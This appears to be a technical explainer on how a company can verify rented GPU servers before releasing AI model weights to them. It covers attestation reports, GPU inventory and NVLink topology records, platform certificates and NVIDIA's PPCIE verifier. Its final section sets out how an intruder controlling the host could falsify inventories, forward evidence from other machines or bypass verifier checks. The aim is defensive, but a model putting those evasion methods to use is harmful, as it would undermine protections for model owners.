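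NVIDIA has the broadest documented support. Its *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists device attestation for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin platforms. Confidential computing on the H100 became generally available in April 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*. The Blackwell parts include the HGX B200 and HGX B300 boards used in eight-GPU servers, and the RTX PRO 6000, which Google Cloud offers in confidential virtual machines.

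NVIDIA's list does not include older GPUs. Nertney says the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 encrypted it, and Ampere systems added an external chip that could reject revoked versions. These features protect the GPU's boot, but they don't give a remote company the signed report and isolation that began with Hopper. The Ampere name in NVIDIA's claims suggests some Ampere parts can produce a report, so an owner would need to check the specific model.

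Google's accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), are only now gaining comparable protection. In November 2026, Google and AMD announced the TPU 8tx, a confidential inference system that pairs Google's chips with AMD processors. AMD says the system verifies the accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD's white paper on trusted input and output describes a general mechanism of this kind, in which the virtual machine obtains the device's identity and configuration, decides whether to trust the device, and can then let it use private memory without a bounce buffer.

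Companies can't rely on the TPU 8tx yet. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* lists it as "coming soon" and notes that Google has given no shipping date. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that key security details remain unpublished. It adds that, according to Google's current documentation, customers can't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines, which rules out existing TPUs for the rental example.

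Attestation support in AMD's Instinct AI accelerators is less clear. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* documents signed measurements and reference manifests for the Alveo MA35D, a video processing card, but there appears to be no equivalent public guide for Instinct GPUs. AMD may provide attestation to large customers privately, but a company should ask for a working demonstration before planning to send weights to an Instinct server.

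### What the protection costs in speed

Attestation usually happens once, before the company releases its key, so it doesn't delay individual requests. Encrypting data between the host and the GPU causes a continuing slowdown. Nertney put the H100's encrypted transfer rate at about 4 GB per second, so the company's 140 GB of weights would take about 35 seconds to pass through one connection. Calculations inside the GPU are barely slowed because the data there is not encrypted.

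NVIDIA published its own measurements for Blackwell in July 2026. It ran Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, at 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 system with Intel's confidential virtual machines, and compared the same setup with confidential computing on and off at 4 to 256 concurrent requests. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% for inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens each, and by 1.0% to 3.6% for inputs of 8,192 tokens and outputs of 1,024. NVIDIA summarizes performance as up to 98% of the unprotected level, but the worst case in its table is 92.5%.

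NVIDIA attributes much of the loss to the extra work of sending each task to the GPU securely, and says that work matters less when each task is larger. Its test used recent changes to the serving software that reduce this overhead, including one that lets the GPU keep working while the host reads back the latest token.

Yin and Wang (2026) found a much larger loss in *The Serialized Bridge*, 13% to 27% when serving language models on the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000. Matrix multiplication on the B300 still ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and they trace most of the loss to data passing between the virtual machine and the GPU. Different software may explain some of the gap with NVIDIA's results. Both NVIDIA and Phala, where Yin and Wang work, have a commercial interest in confidential computing, which Phala sells as a service. For the rented server, NVIDIA's figures are best read as what a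 well-tuned system can achieve, and an operator who installs standard software may lose considerably more.

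## How are the GPUs in a machine and their connections recorded?

A GPU attestation report describes one GPU. If the company that rents the server receives eight good reports, it knows that eight genuine GPUs run approved firmware. It doesn't know whether the server contains a ninth, or how the eight are connected. The connections matter because a model with 140 GB of weights doesn't fit in one 80 GB H100. The server has to split the model across GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs.

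The GPU inventory lists the GPUs and switches in a machine by type and individual identity. The GPU topology records which GPUs, switches and processors are connected to each other. The Trusted Computing Group defines a device's topology as a graph, meaning a set of points with lines between them. In a GPU topology, the points are the components and the lines are their connections. Two servers can have matching inventories but different topologies, for instance if a GPU in one of them has lost its connection to a switch.

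### "An H100" and "this H100"

A class identity names a type of component, such as an H100, while an instance identity names one unit, such as the H100 with a particular serial number. Different components sometimes share a marketing name, so the Trusted Computing Group suggests using arbitrary names that are unique worldwide as class identities. If two different components had the same class name, a verifier could not determine which reference values to use and might wrongly reject a machine.

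Instance identities differ in how hard they are to fake. The manufacturer intends a serial number or network address to be unique, but any software that has read it can repeat it. A private key inside the chip, such as the H100's fused key, is stronger evidence because the chip can prove that it holds the key. However, changing the key requires a new certificate.

Instance identities also let outsiders track a component as it moves. Leaving the serial number out of the evidence doesn't prevent this if the evidence is signed with a key whose certificate is unique to the component. The Trusted Computing Group mentions group signatures as a remedy, which show that some member of a group signed without revealing which one.

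### Three views of a machine's composition

In the 2026 draft of its attestation framework, the Trusted Computing Group describes three ways to establish what a device consists of.

One view of a machine comes from its boot measurements, which are evidence of which components took part and sometimes in what order. This view can be incomplete on a partitioned machine. For example, a virtual machine that controls two of the eight GPUs can collect evidence from only those two.

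Another way to record the hardware is enumeration, in which a controller queries each position on a bus to identify what is attached there. In a server, the main bus is PCI Express (PCIe), which connects the processor to GPUs, network cards and drives. Enumeration finds parts added after the machine left the factory. But bus controllers generally have no trustworthy way to collect claims about the devices, and a device that doesn't respond isn't detected.

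The third view is a taxonomy, which describes the parts of a type of machine. For an eight-GPU server, it might list a GPU board with eight GPUs and four switches. The manufacturer can sign this description, but it can't be used to detect later changes to a machine.

According to the draft, a full description may combine these views. For the rented server, the manufacturer's description would list the parts that should be present, enumeration would find the parts that respond, and signed reports would confirm the identity of those that can sign. The draft warns that manufacturers can't reasonably publish an expected topology for a bus with removable devices, because they don't know what the owner will plug in. This is less of a problem for the GPUs and switches in a Hopper server, because they share a board with fixed wiring.

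According to the draft, an attacker may also combine genuine components in a malicious way. A verifier that checks each component separately could approve them all and miss the attack.

### Who vouches for a list of GPUs

A company can get a GPU inventory from four sources:

| Source | Who vouches for the list | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe enumeration and driver tools | The host's software | Type, and usually the individual GPU; driver tools can also show NVLink connections | A compromised host can report any list |
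| Management controller | The controller's firmware | Type and often serial number | The owner controls it, and it may get some data from the host |
| Platform certificate | The server's manufacturer | Type, and serial number where listed | It describes the machine when the manufacturer issued it |
| Signed device reports | Each device and its maker | Type and individual device | It omits devices that nobody asks or that cannot sign |

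Tools on the host are the easiest way to record the GPUs and their connections. The operating system lists the devices on the PCIe bus, which in a Hopper server include both GPUs and switches, and NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` program adds each GPU's own identifier. The NVLink connections between the GPUs and switches do not appear on the PCIe bus, so software has to get those from NVIDIA's driver. All of this information passes through the host's kernel, which an intruder with administrator rights may control.

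The management controller is a separate computer, so an intruder on the host may be unable to change its records. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a NIST demonstration that included such controllers. Dell's controller, iDRAC, holds a private key and a signed certificate that lists the server's parts. Dell's checking tool challenges the controller to prove that it has the key before the tool compares any parts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's controller makes the server's certificate available through its own interface. Neither arrangement helps much if the company suspects the server's owner, who can log in to the controller and replace its firmware with any version the controller accepts.

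Signed reports rely least on the host. The NIST demonstration connected three Seagate hard drives that could sign statements about themselves, though it didn't test a GPU. The checking tool verified each drive's certificate, sent a timestamp for the drive to sign, and then requested a signed report of the drive's firmware with a random nonce. A timestamp is a weaker challenge than a nonce, because someone with earlier access to the drive could have had it sign future times. Diamond and colleagues then recorded the drives as parts of the server in their asset database. The signatures proved which drives had responded, but the link to that particular server came from the software that ran the check.

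### From the factory to the buyer

A platform certificate is a manufacturer's signed list of a machine's components, bound to that machine's TPM. Schiffman and Wiseman (2024), in *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology*, explain how the binding works:

1. The TPM's maker signs a certificate for the chip's endorsement key.
2. The server's maker attaches the TPM to the motherboard and lists the components it has installed.
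3. The server's maker signs the platform certificate, which contains this list and a reference to the endorsement key's certificate.
4. The buyer verifies both signatures, checks that the machine contains the named TPM, and compares the list with the delivered parts.

A reseller or system integrator who adds parts can issue a further certificate, so the record can follow the machine through several companies.

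The platform certificate usually has no key of its own, so a copy proves nothing about the machine that presents it. The buyer needs the TPM to prove that it holds the endorsement key, as in credential activation. Intel's tool in the NIST demonstration checks that the endorsement key's serial number matches the one in the certificate, which is weaker because a dishonest host could report the expected number.

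Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel supplied machines for the demonstration. Intel's process began in the factory, where one program recorded the TPM's details and the serial and batch numbers of the components. The factory uploaded the resulting files for signing, and the buyer later downloaded them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise stored its signed certificate in the server during manufacture, so a buyer could check the machine without a network connection.

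For the comparison, Diamond and colleagues started the Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers from a separate operating system, loaded over the network. This is a sensible precaution because it prevents the installed operating system from altering the scan, although the server's firmware still could. Dell's tool reports a mismatch if someone has replaced or removed a listed part, and logs the expected parts and the parts it found.

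Diamond and colleagues ran modest failure tests. They gave Intel's tool the component file for a different machine, then the wrong platform certificate, and it rejected both. They also changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring software detected the change. These tests show that the comparison works when the scan is accurate, but not what happens when an intruder falsifies the scan. Diamond and colleagues say their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. One of the main tools, the US National Security Agency's HIRS, was a prototype that its developers did not intend for production use.

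### After a repair

A certificate issued in the factory no longer matches the machine once a technician replaces a part. The current standard solution is to issue a delta certificate, which lists the changes and refers to the original certificate. Successive repairs produce a chain of delta certificates that leads back to the manufacturer's original list of parts.

The machine's owner generally signs the delta certificates. That suits an organisation that checks its own computers, but when the machine is rented, the owner may be the party under suspicion. If the data centre certifies that it replaced a GPU, the company has the manufacturer's signature for the original parts but only the data centre's for the new one. For Dell repairs, Dell's technicians generate a new list in the field, and the Dell authority that signed the original list signs the new one. The company then has to trust Dell's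 technicians and their tools, but not the data centre's signature.

### Whether the certificates cover GPUs and links

The certificate format allows a manufacturer to list GPUs. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) gives GPUs their own class value and defines them as processors that parallelise work for graphics, computing and artificial intelligence. But manufacturers may use a different registry or give only the general category, so a certificate could describe an H100 merely as a processor.

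The NIST demonstration provides no evidence that GPUs were covered in practice. Its three servers were general-purpose models, and Intel's scan read parts including the processor, memory, drives, power supplies and network devices, but no GPU. A buyer of an AI server should therefore ask for a sample certificate and check that it lists all eight GPUs and their serial numbers.

Connections are harder to include, because the certificate is essentially a parts list and the registry classifies parts. Schiffman and Wiseman describe a new version of the certificate, which was in public review in January 2024, with extensible fields called traits. A manufacturer might be able to use traits to describe connections, but no published platform certificate seems to record the NVLink connections of an AI server.

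### What the standard registers contain

The TPM's boot record doesn't fill this gap. The firmware profile of the Trusted Computing Group reserves none of PCRs 0 to 7 for a complete GPU topology. The registers may contain several pieces of related information:

- PCR 0 should include firmware measurements from components built into the machine, if they support SPDM.
- PCR 1 should include the table of devices mentioned earlier, along with descriptions of the hardware from the firmware's standard SMBIOS tables. These can show, for example, how many memory slots the machine has and how many are full.
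- PCRs 2 and 3 can include the drivers, firmware and settings of add-in devices.

The table of devices is a poor inventory of individual GPUs because the profile bars serial numbers from the PCRs. TianoCore's draft guide, *Checklist for Platform Developers*, therefore tells developers to remove instance data from the SMBIOS tables before measuring them. So a verifier that relies on PCR 1 may be unable to tell one H100 from another. A list of PCIe devices also would not show the NVLink connections.

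Some of these measurements may be missing. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to let owners choose which optional items are measured into PCR 1. The firmware must then log which items are enabled, in the manufacturer's own format, so a verifier should read that entry before concluding anything from a missing device table. ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide*, a software vendor's support page, also says that not all manufacturers follow the profile strictly and that some omit listed events.

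### A record of 12 parts and 32 connections

An operator who wants the topology in a PCR therefore has to write software that records it. Suppose the rented server has GPUs G1 to G8 and switches S1 to S4, and every GPU connects to every switch. There are then 8 × 4 = 32 GPU-switch pairs. An H100 has 18 NVLink connections, so it reaches each switch through four or five of them, but the software records each pair only once.

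The software writes one line for each part, with its type and identity, and one line for each connected pair:

| Lines in the record | Number | Changed if a GPU is replaced | Changed if a switch is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Connections | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 44 | 5 | 9 |

The format has to be exact because the software will hash the record. The software sorts the lines because the driver might find G3 before G1 on one boot, and the same machine would then produce a different hash. It always writes the GPU before the switch, to avoid listing G1–S1 and S1–G1 as separate connections. It also marks where each field ends, because otherwise the identifiers "G1" and "12" would run together into the same characters as "G11" and "2".

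The software now hashes the 44 lines and extends the result into a register. In the toy example from the section on registers, the register held 970 after the kernel started. If the record's toy hash is 205, the register changes to 365, the remainder when 31 × 970 + 205 = 30,275 is divided by 997. A real server would use a register that its other software doesn't use. The software also adds the full record to the event log. A verifier can then recompute the record's hash, replay the log, and check that the result matches the TPM's quote.

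Suppose a technician replaces G5 with a new H100, G9. The lines for G5 and its connections to S1, S2, S3 and S4 change. The other 39 lines stay the same, but the hash still changes. If the new toy hash is 618, the register ends at 778 instead of 365. With SHA-256, about half of the 256 bits would change. A verifier could tell from the two full records whether the technician had replaced one GPU or the whole board, but not from the two hashes alone.

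A verifier can detect only changes that alter the record. Swapping G1 and G2 doesn't alter this one, because both connect to all four switches and no line gives a position on the board. An operator who wants to detect such swaps has to add positions to the record. If G5 loses all its connections to S2, the record drops to 31 connection lines and the hash changes. If G5 loses only one of its several NVLink connections to S2, the two are still connected, so the record doesn't change.

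### Exact lists and class-level rules

The simplest policy is to approve one hash and refuse everything else. This detects any substitution, including one H100 for another, but it also rejects the server after every legitimate repair. A fleet of 1,000 such servers has 8,000 GPUs. If 1% of them need replacing in a month, the operator has to approve new records for up to 80 servers, not counting failed switches.

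A class-level rule could instead require eight H100s, four switches and a connection between each GPU and each switch. The server would pass before and after G9 replaced G5, but would fail if the technician installed a different model or left a switch disconnected. The verifier can apply this rule to the full record. Alternatively, the software could hash a second record that lists board positions instead of serial numbers. Every correctly assembled server of that model would then produce the same hash, so the verifier would need only one reference value for the fleet.

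A verifier whose rule accepts any GPU of a given model still needs each GPU's identity to count the GPUs. Without identities, a verifier that receives eight valid reports from H100s can't tell whether they came from eight GPUs or from one GPU that answered eight times. The rule can require eight different identities without specifying which eight.

A class-level rule accepts any GPUs of the right type, so somebody could replace all eight with others, perhaps stolen or physically altered, and the server would still pass. For releasing a model key, this rule seems reasonable if every GPU also provides a fresh signed report, because the company mainly needs sound GPUs and has no particular reason to prefer G5 to G9. An exact list is more useful to someone who tracks individual chips, such as an owner worried about theft or a government that wants to know where they are. The company could also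 use both, releasing the key under the class-level rule but asking for a repair record whenever a GPU's identity changes.

Someone also has to publish the expected composition. The Trusted Computing Group describes a manifest in which a server's maker copies its suppliers' reference values into one list and signs it. The verifier then needs to trust only the server's maker, which includes trusting it to copy the values correctly. But the maker may have to issue a new manifest whenever a supplier updates a component, which could happen often in a server with this many parts.

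### What a signed inventory proves

Suppose an intruder controls the software that writes the record. Somebody removes G5 from the server, but the software still lists it with its four connections. The 44 lines are unchanged, so their toy hash is still 205, the register still ends at 365, and the TPM signs that value. The signature is valid and the event log replays correctly. The intruder could also leave a ninth GPU off the list.

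The TPM can't detect a false inventory because it only stores the hash that the host sends. If host software writes the inventory, the signed hash proves only what that software reported, which may differ from what is installed. The hash still protects the record against later changes.

The record is more credible if the verifier can trust the program that wrote it. The company could include that program in its measured operating system image and check the image before reading the inventory. For enumerated parts, the Trusted Computing Group recommends that a verifier check the evidence a program's findings depend on against reference values before judging the findings themselves. This would detect an intruder who replaced the program before it started. An intruder who took control of the kernel afterwards might still give the approved program false information.

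Signed GPU reports further reduce the dependence on the host. The company can send a fresh nonce to each of the eight listed GPUs. A host without G5 can't produce G5's signature by itself, but it might get the signature from G5 in another machine. The host can forward reports without being trusted, so reports that arrive together didn't necessarily come from one server.

Connections and missing entries are even harder to verify. A GPU's signature proves which GPU signed the report, but the company learns about that GPU's connections only if the signed report includes them. NVIDIA's checks for Protected PCIe rely on reports that do. If the host leaves a ninth GPU off the list, that GPU is never asked for a report, so the company can receive eight valid reports from a server that contains nine GPUs.

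## How can a machine be held to its expected GPU topology?

Even if nobody has hidden a ninth GPU, eight valid reports don't show that the GPUs are connected as the company expects. Seven reports might come from the rented server and one from a server in the next rack. Or all eight GPUs might be in the right machine but exchange data through a switch with altered firmware. When one confidential virtual machine uses all eight GPUs of a Hopper server, the NVLink traffic between them passes through the NVSwitch chips unencrypted, so a compromised switch could read or change the model's intermediate results while the GPUs' own measurements still matched.

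NVIDIA's Protected PCIe (PPCIE) mode gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four switches. The mode's verifier, a program that runs in the virtual machine, checks the GPUs, the switches and the connections between them.

### From device count to ready state

NVIDIA's *Architecture*, part of the verifier's documentation, sets out the order of the checks:

1. The verifier counts the GPUs and switches.
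2. It checks that each GPU, and then each switch, is in the right mode for confidential computing.
3. It collects a signed report from each GPU, and either local software or NVIDIA's remote service appraises the reports.
4. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
5. If the switches pass, it checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration.
6. It works out the overall result and sets the GPUs to the ready state, which NVIDIA's driver requires before it runs any work.

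The topology check has to come after the signature check because it depends on what the devices report about their connections. Until the verifier has checked the signatures, an intruder could have written those reports.

Switch attestation closely resembles GPU attestation. According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, the verifier checks the switch's certificates, signature and nonce, compares its measurements with reference values, and records whether secure boot and debugging are on. A switch needs only one reference manifest, for its BIOS, while a GPU needs two.

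NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run on eight GPUs and four switches. The verifier generated one nonce for the GPUs and a different one for the switches. The current version also accepts a nonce from the user, and the company should supply its own, as it would for a single GPU.

### What the devices sign and what the driver supplies

NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify which fields the topology check compares, but the signed reports contain suitable ones. A GPU's report can list the switches that the GPU connects to, and a switch's report can give the switch's own identifier and list the GPUs it connects to. NVIDIA calls these identifiers physical data interfaces, or PDIs.

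NVIDIA's published source code for its GPU verifier reads the GPU's list of switch identifiers from the SPDM measurement response, which the GPU signs. The host can withhold the list but can't edit it without invalidating the signature.

Other facts come from the drivers, which run on the server's main processor:

| Fact | Source | Does a device sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs and switches | Enumeration through the drivers | No |
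| Whether the GPUs are in PPCIE mode, as the code reads it | GPU driver | No |
| Mode flag in newer GPU reports | GPU | Yes |
| Switches connected to a GPU | GPU | Yes |
| A switch's own identifier | Switch | Yes |
| GPUs connected to a switch | Switch | Yes |

The mode flag has three values, for single-GPU mode, PPCIE, and the multi-GPU mode that NVIDIA introduced with Blackwell. Reports in the older format don't contain the flag. The published code uses it to reject a set of GPUs that mixes single-GPU mode with Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, but gets the PPCIE status from the driver. A company that reads the raw reports could require the PPCIE flag on all eight GPUs, if their firmware supplies it, and depend less on the driver.

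### Eight GPUs, four switches and two sets of lists

In a sound server with the GPUs G1 to G8 and the switches S1 to S4 from the previous section, each GPU's report lists all four switches, and each switch's report lists all eight GPUs. Each of the 8 × 4 = 32 connections therefore appears twice, once in a report signed by the GPU and once in a report signed by the switch. This is a sufficient test reconstructed from the available fields, and NVIDIA's own comparison may differ in detail.

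| Situation | Lists from the GPUs | Lists from the switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound server | All eight contain S1, S2, S3, S4 | All four contain G1 to G8 | Pass |
| G5 has lost its connection to S2 | G5's list contains only S1, S3, S4 | S2's list lacks G5 | Fail |
| G8 is in another server, with switches T1 to T4 | G8's list contains T1 to T4 | No list contains G8 | Fail |
| A foreign switch, X3, has taken the place of S3 | All eight contain X3 instead of S3 | S3, now elsewhere, can't list G1 to G8 | Fail |

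In the third case, an intruder who wanted the server to pass would have to make G8 sign a list containing S1 to S4. G8 composes its list from its own connections, so the intruder would need to extract G8's key or alter its firmware, which should change its measurements. In the last case, X3 could be a genuine NVSwitch with vulnerable firmware. The intruder presents S3's clean report instead of X3's, but the GPUs' lists still include X3.

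NVIDIA's claims include an identifier for the switch itself but no equivalent for the GPU. A company that has only the claims therefore may not be able to look up G5 in S2's list. It can still rule out an unknown GPU by counting. If eight different GPUs sign that they connect to S2, and S2 signs that it connects to exactly eight GPUs, then S2's list contains no other GPU. This works only if the firmware at both ends reports its connections truthfully and each of the eight reports carries a different individual identifier.

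The same count would reveal a ninth GPU attached to the switches, but not one in an ordinary PCIe slot with no NVLink connection, because it wouldn't appear in any switch's list. The test might also miss the loss of one of the four or five parallel connections between G5 and S2. NVIDIA describes the entries as unique, which suggests that S2 appears once in G5's list however many connections they share. That fault would slow the server down but wouldn't give an unknown device access.

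More seriously, the test shows only that twelve devices belong together. Twelve consistent reports from a different, sound server would also pass. The company needs separate evidence that these devices are attached to its own virtual machine.

The connection lists are also optional, and only version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims format defines them. A company that receives a version 2.0 token, or a newer token without the lists, needs the devices' original reports to repeat the topology test.

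### Who can override the constraints

NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for the verifier requires an eight-GPU, four-switch system assigned to a single tenant, and the server's operator makes that assignment. In Lenovo Press's setup instructions, an administrator on the host uses NVIDIA's command-line tool to set the GPUs' mode before giving them to the virtual machine. The same administrator could choose a different mode or withhold a GPU. The verifier is meant to detect such changes. If the operator withholds one GPU, the virtual machine receives only seven and cannot produce eight different reports. The operator can always refuse to provide a working server, but that doesn't expose the weights.

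NVIDIA's documents appear to conflict on whether users can change the policy that decides which results are acceptable. In the example run, NVIDIA describes the policy files as built in and "not configurable", but the *Quick Start Guide* includes an option for users to supply their own. The example uses the command format of version 1, which NVIDIA has since deprecated, so the restriction probably applies to that version. Anyone with root privileges (full administrator rights) inside the virtual machine could edit even a built-in policy file, or replace the verifier with a program that prints the same success messages.

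The ready state has a similar weakness. The verifier needs root privileges to set it, and NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe any check by the GPU that the verifier ran or that its result was good. Other software with the same privileges could presumably set it too. The ready state helps prevent accidents by stopping an application from sending data to the GPUs before the checks have finished. But it's poor evidence for a remote company, particularly as the GPU's report doesn't include it.

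These weaknesses matter less if the company controls the virtual machine's image. It can build the verifier and policy into a measured image, attest that image through the main processor, and only then release the key to the weights. The company could also check the twelve reports on its own premises. Version 2 of the verifier can load saved evidence from files, but its listed prerequisites still include the eight-GPU system and its drivers. A company that wants a verifier entirely outside the rented server may therefore have to write the topology comparison itself.

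### Plain text on Hopper, encryption on Blackwell

The switches need attestation because PPCIE trusts NVLink to carry unencrypted data, a compromise NVIDIA made for speed. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains that confidential computing would normally treat NVLink and the switches as untrusted, so each GPU would have to encrypt its data before sending it over NVLink, and the receiving GPU would have to decrypt it. On Hopper, the copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, does this work. Sending everything through it adds delay and restricts how programs can transfer data.

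The main processor and the GPUs still encrypt the data they exchange over the PCIe bus. But a Hopper customer now has to trust four more chips and the wiring between them. Switch attestation checks the chips' firmware, and the topology check covers which chips are connected. Neither hides the data from someone who can physically tap an NVLink connection.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, and NVIDIA lists support for up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption on its HGX B200 and HGX B300 boards. Software support arrived later than the chips. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink was missing from a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and was told that an upcoming release would support it. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. An operator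 with suitable hardware but older software might therefore be unable to offer eight-GPU confidential virtual machines with NVLink.

| Mode | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | NVLink traffic | Who can read that traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU | 1 | None between the virtual machine's GPUs | Not applicable |
| PPCIE (Hopper) | All 8, with 4 switches | Plain text | GPUs, switches, anyone who taps a connection |
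| Multi-GPU (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | GPUs |

For the rented server, Blackwell's design seems clearly better, because a switch with bad firmware handles only encrypted data. The switch could still delay or drop the data, and perhaps infer something from its volume and timing. Encryption also doesn't remove the need to identify the GPUs, since an encrypted connection to the wrong GPU would still give it the data. The company still needs a good report, with the multi-GPU flag set, from every GPU that shares the traffic.

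The topology check described above is part of PPCIE, which NVIDIA defines as Hopper's form of multi-GPU attestation, so a company renting a B200 server cannot assume that the same check runs there. Verification software also has to distinguish the modes. Google Cloud's API, for example, has separate evidence types for single-GPU, PPCIE and multi-GPU attestation.

### Groups of one, groups of eight

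On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can have no more than one GPU in single-GPU mode, according to NVIDIA, and must have all eight in PPCIE mode. The company's 140 GB of weights would fit across two 80 GB H100s, leaving 20 GB for everything else. But Hopper has no confidential mode for two GPUs, so the company has to rent all eight GPUs or compress the model until it fits on one.

An operator can't mix the modes on one server. NVIDIA supports either all GPUs in single-GPU mode, each available to a different virtual machine, or all GPUs in PPCIE mode. For confidential containers, which package an application to run inside such a virtual machine, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires the operator to configure every GPU on the host for confidential computing and assign all of them to one virtual machine.

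These restrictions simplify the topology test. One customer has the whole board, so the verifier always expects eight GPUs, four switches and 32 connected pairs, and treats any other device on the switches as an error. If a customer could take any three GPUs, the verifier would need to know which connections the operator had switched off and whether another customer's GPUs shared the switches.

Blackwell may be more flexible, because NVIDIA says its multi-GPU support covers up to eight GPUs. An operator should test groups of fewer than eight before selling them.

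Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, can appraise a virtual machine's processor evidence and its GPUs together. It checks the processor evidence itself and normally forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's remote service. According to Intel (2026), one request can include at most eight GPUs, the number on a full Hopper or Blackwell board.

The resulting token has an overall result for the GPUs and a separate set of claims for each one. Intel recommends the overall result as the main field for a policy to check. But Intel's sample token includes no switches or connection lists, so a good overall result doesn't establish the topology. On a Hopper server, a company that checked only the overall result could accept eight sound GPUs that exchange unencrypted data through unchecked switches, so it should also run the PPCIE checks.

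### Racks and groups of servers

NVIDIA's newer systems extend NVLink beyond one server. In a rack-scale system, compute trays hold the processors and GPUs, while separate switch trays connect GPUs across the rack. The PPCIE verifier was built for one board with eight GPUs and four switches, so a successful run on such a board is no evidence that a rack has the same protection.

In a guide last updated in March 2026, NVIDIA describes how the switch trays of its GB200 rack systems attest to their firmware. Each tray has a security chip for the management controller, one for the main processor's firmware, one for a programmable logic chip, and one for each of its two NVSwitch chips. All five sign measurements over SPDM. The tray's TPM separately signs a record of the bootloaders and some firmware settings.

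A remote verifier can't query these chips directly. It has to log in to the tray's management controller or operating system, which collects the signed measurements and passes them on. Only the operating system provides the TPM's quotes. A company renting a rack therefore depends on the operator for access, although the signatures prevent the operator from altering the results. If a user requests SPDM measurements through the operating system without supplying a nonce, the management controller generates one, so the company should insist on supplying its own.

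With this evidence, a verifier can find a switch tray that runs outdated firmware. The guide does not describe how to compare the connections between GPUs and switches, so it leaves the rack's topology unproven. If every tray returned a good report, the company would have evidence that each part is sound but not of how the parts are connected, as with the eight good GPU reports at the start of this section.

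NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, with confidential computing across NVLink. But the product page does not explain how a customer would verify which devices belong to the domain. A buyer should ask which device signs the list of 72 GPUs, and whether the verifier can compare that list with reports from the GPUs themselves. If Intel's service were still limited to eight GPUs per request, checking all 72 through it would take nine requests, and someone would have to combine the results and check for duplicates.

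Ordinary servers exchange data with each other over a network instead of NVLink. Suppose the company rents two Hopper servers for a larger model. It can run the PPCIE verifier on both and check 16 GPUs and 8 switches, but each run covers only the connections inside one server. The company has to secure the network between the servers itself, for example by having their virtual machines attest to each other before they set up an encrypted connection. The network switches then carry only encrypted data, so the company doesn't need to know exactly which cables join the two servers. This protects the model's data, but someone who wants to know how many servers the owner has joined together would need other evidence.

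## What can a compromised host still hide?

A remote verifier reaches the TPM and the GPUs only through the host's software, which carries the nonce to the chip and brings back the signed answer. An intruder who controls that software can therefore intercept the evidence before it reaches the verifier. Suppose the rented server boots exactly the approved software on Monday. On Wednesday an intruder exploits a bug in the running kernel and gains full control of the host. The company's next check is on Thursday. Assume for now that the model runs without a confidential virtual machine.

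### After an honest boot

The intruder can't rewrite Monday's record (970 in the toy example) or copy the attestation key out of a sound TPM to sign false values elsewhere. Restarting the server would clear the registers but raise the TPM's reset count.

The intruder doesn't need to do any of this. On Thursday the company sends a fresh nonce, and the intruder passes it to the TPM. The TPM still signs 970 because no program measured the code that the intruder injected into the running kernel. Linux may also measure files into PCR 10 as it opens them, but an intruder who controls the kernel can stop new measurements.

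Even on a compromised host, a random nonce stops the intruder from replaying old quotes. Keylime's verifier lacked this protection because it used a fixed nonce, according to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. An attacker with root access to a monitored machine could, for example, collect valid quotes while PCR 10 still looked clean, then replay them after running a tool that changes it.

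The host also supplies the event log, so a bug in the verifier's log reader can help the intruder. GitLab's *Hash injection into trusted measurement list* (2026) describes one in Google's go-attestation library. The library failed to skip some vendor-specific bytes in a list of signatures, so it could add extra hashes to a list that the verifier trusts.

The table below shows how far a valid quote and valid GPU reports can be trusted on Thursday. "Protected only at boot" means that the evidence was accurate when the server started, but the intruder could have made it false since.

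| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The TPM signed this quote in answer to this nonce | Protected | The key can't leave a sound TPM |
| The boot measurements are still in the registers | Protected | Software can only extend them |
| The host has not restarted since the last quote | Protected | The quote contains the reset count |
| The GPUs that answered run approved firmware | Protected | Each GPU signs its own report over a fresh nonce |
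| The host runs the approved kernel and programs | Protected only at boot | Nothing measures code injected later |
| The record of opened files is complete | Protected only at boot | The compromised kernel keeps that record |
| The list of GPUs and connections is correct | Protected only at boot | A measured program may have written the first list, but the intruder can write the next |
| The weights in memory match their hash | Protected only at boot | The intruder can change the copy after the check |
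| The evidence comes from the machine doing the work | Unprotected | The host can forward requests to another machine |
| The host will answer when asked | Unprotected | The host can drop or delay any message |
| Data in ordinary memory stays secret | Unprotected | The kernel can read all of it |

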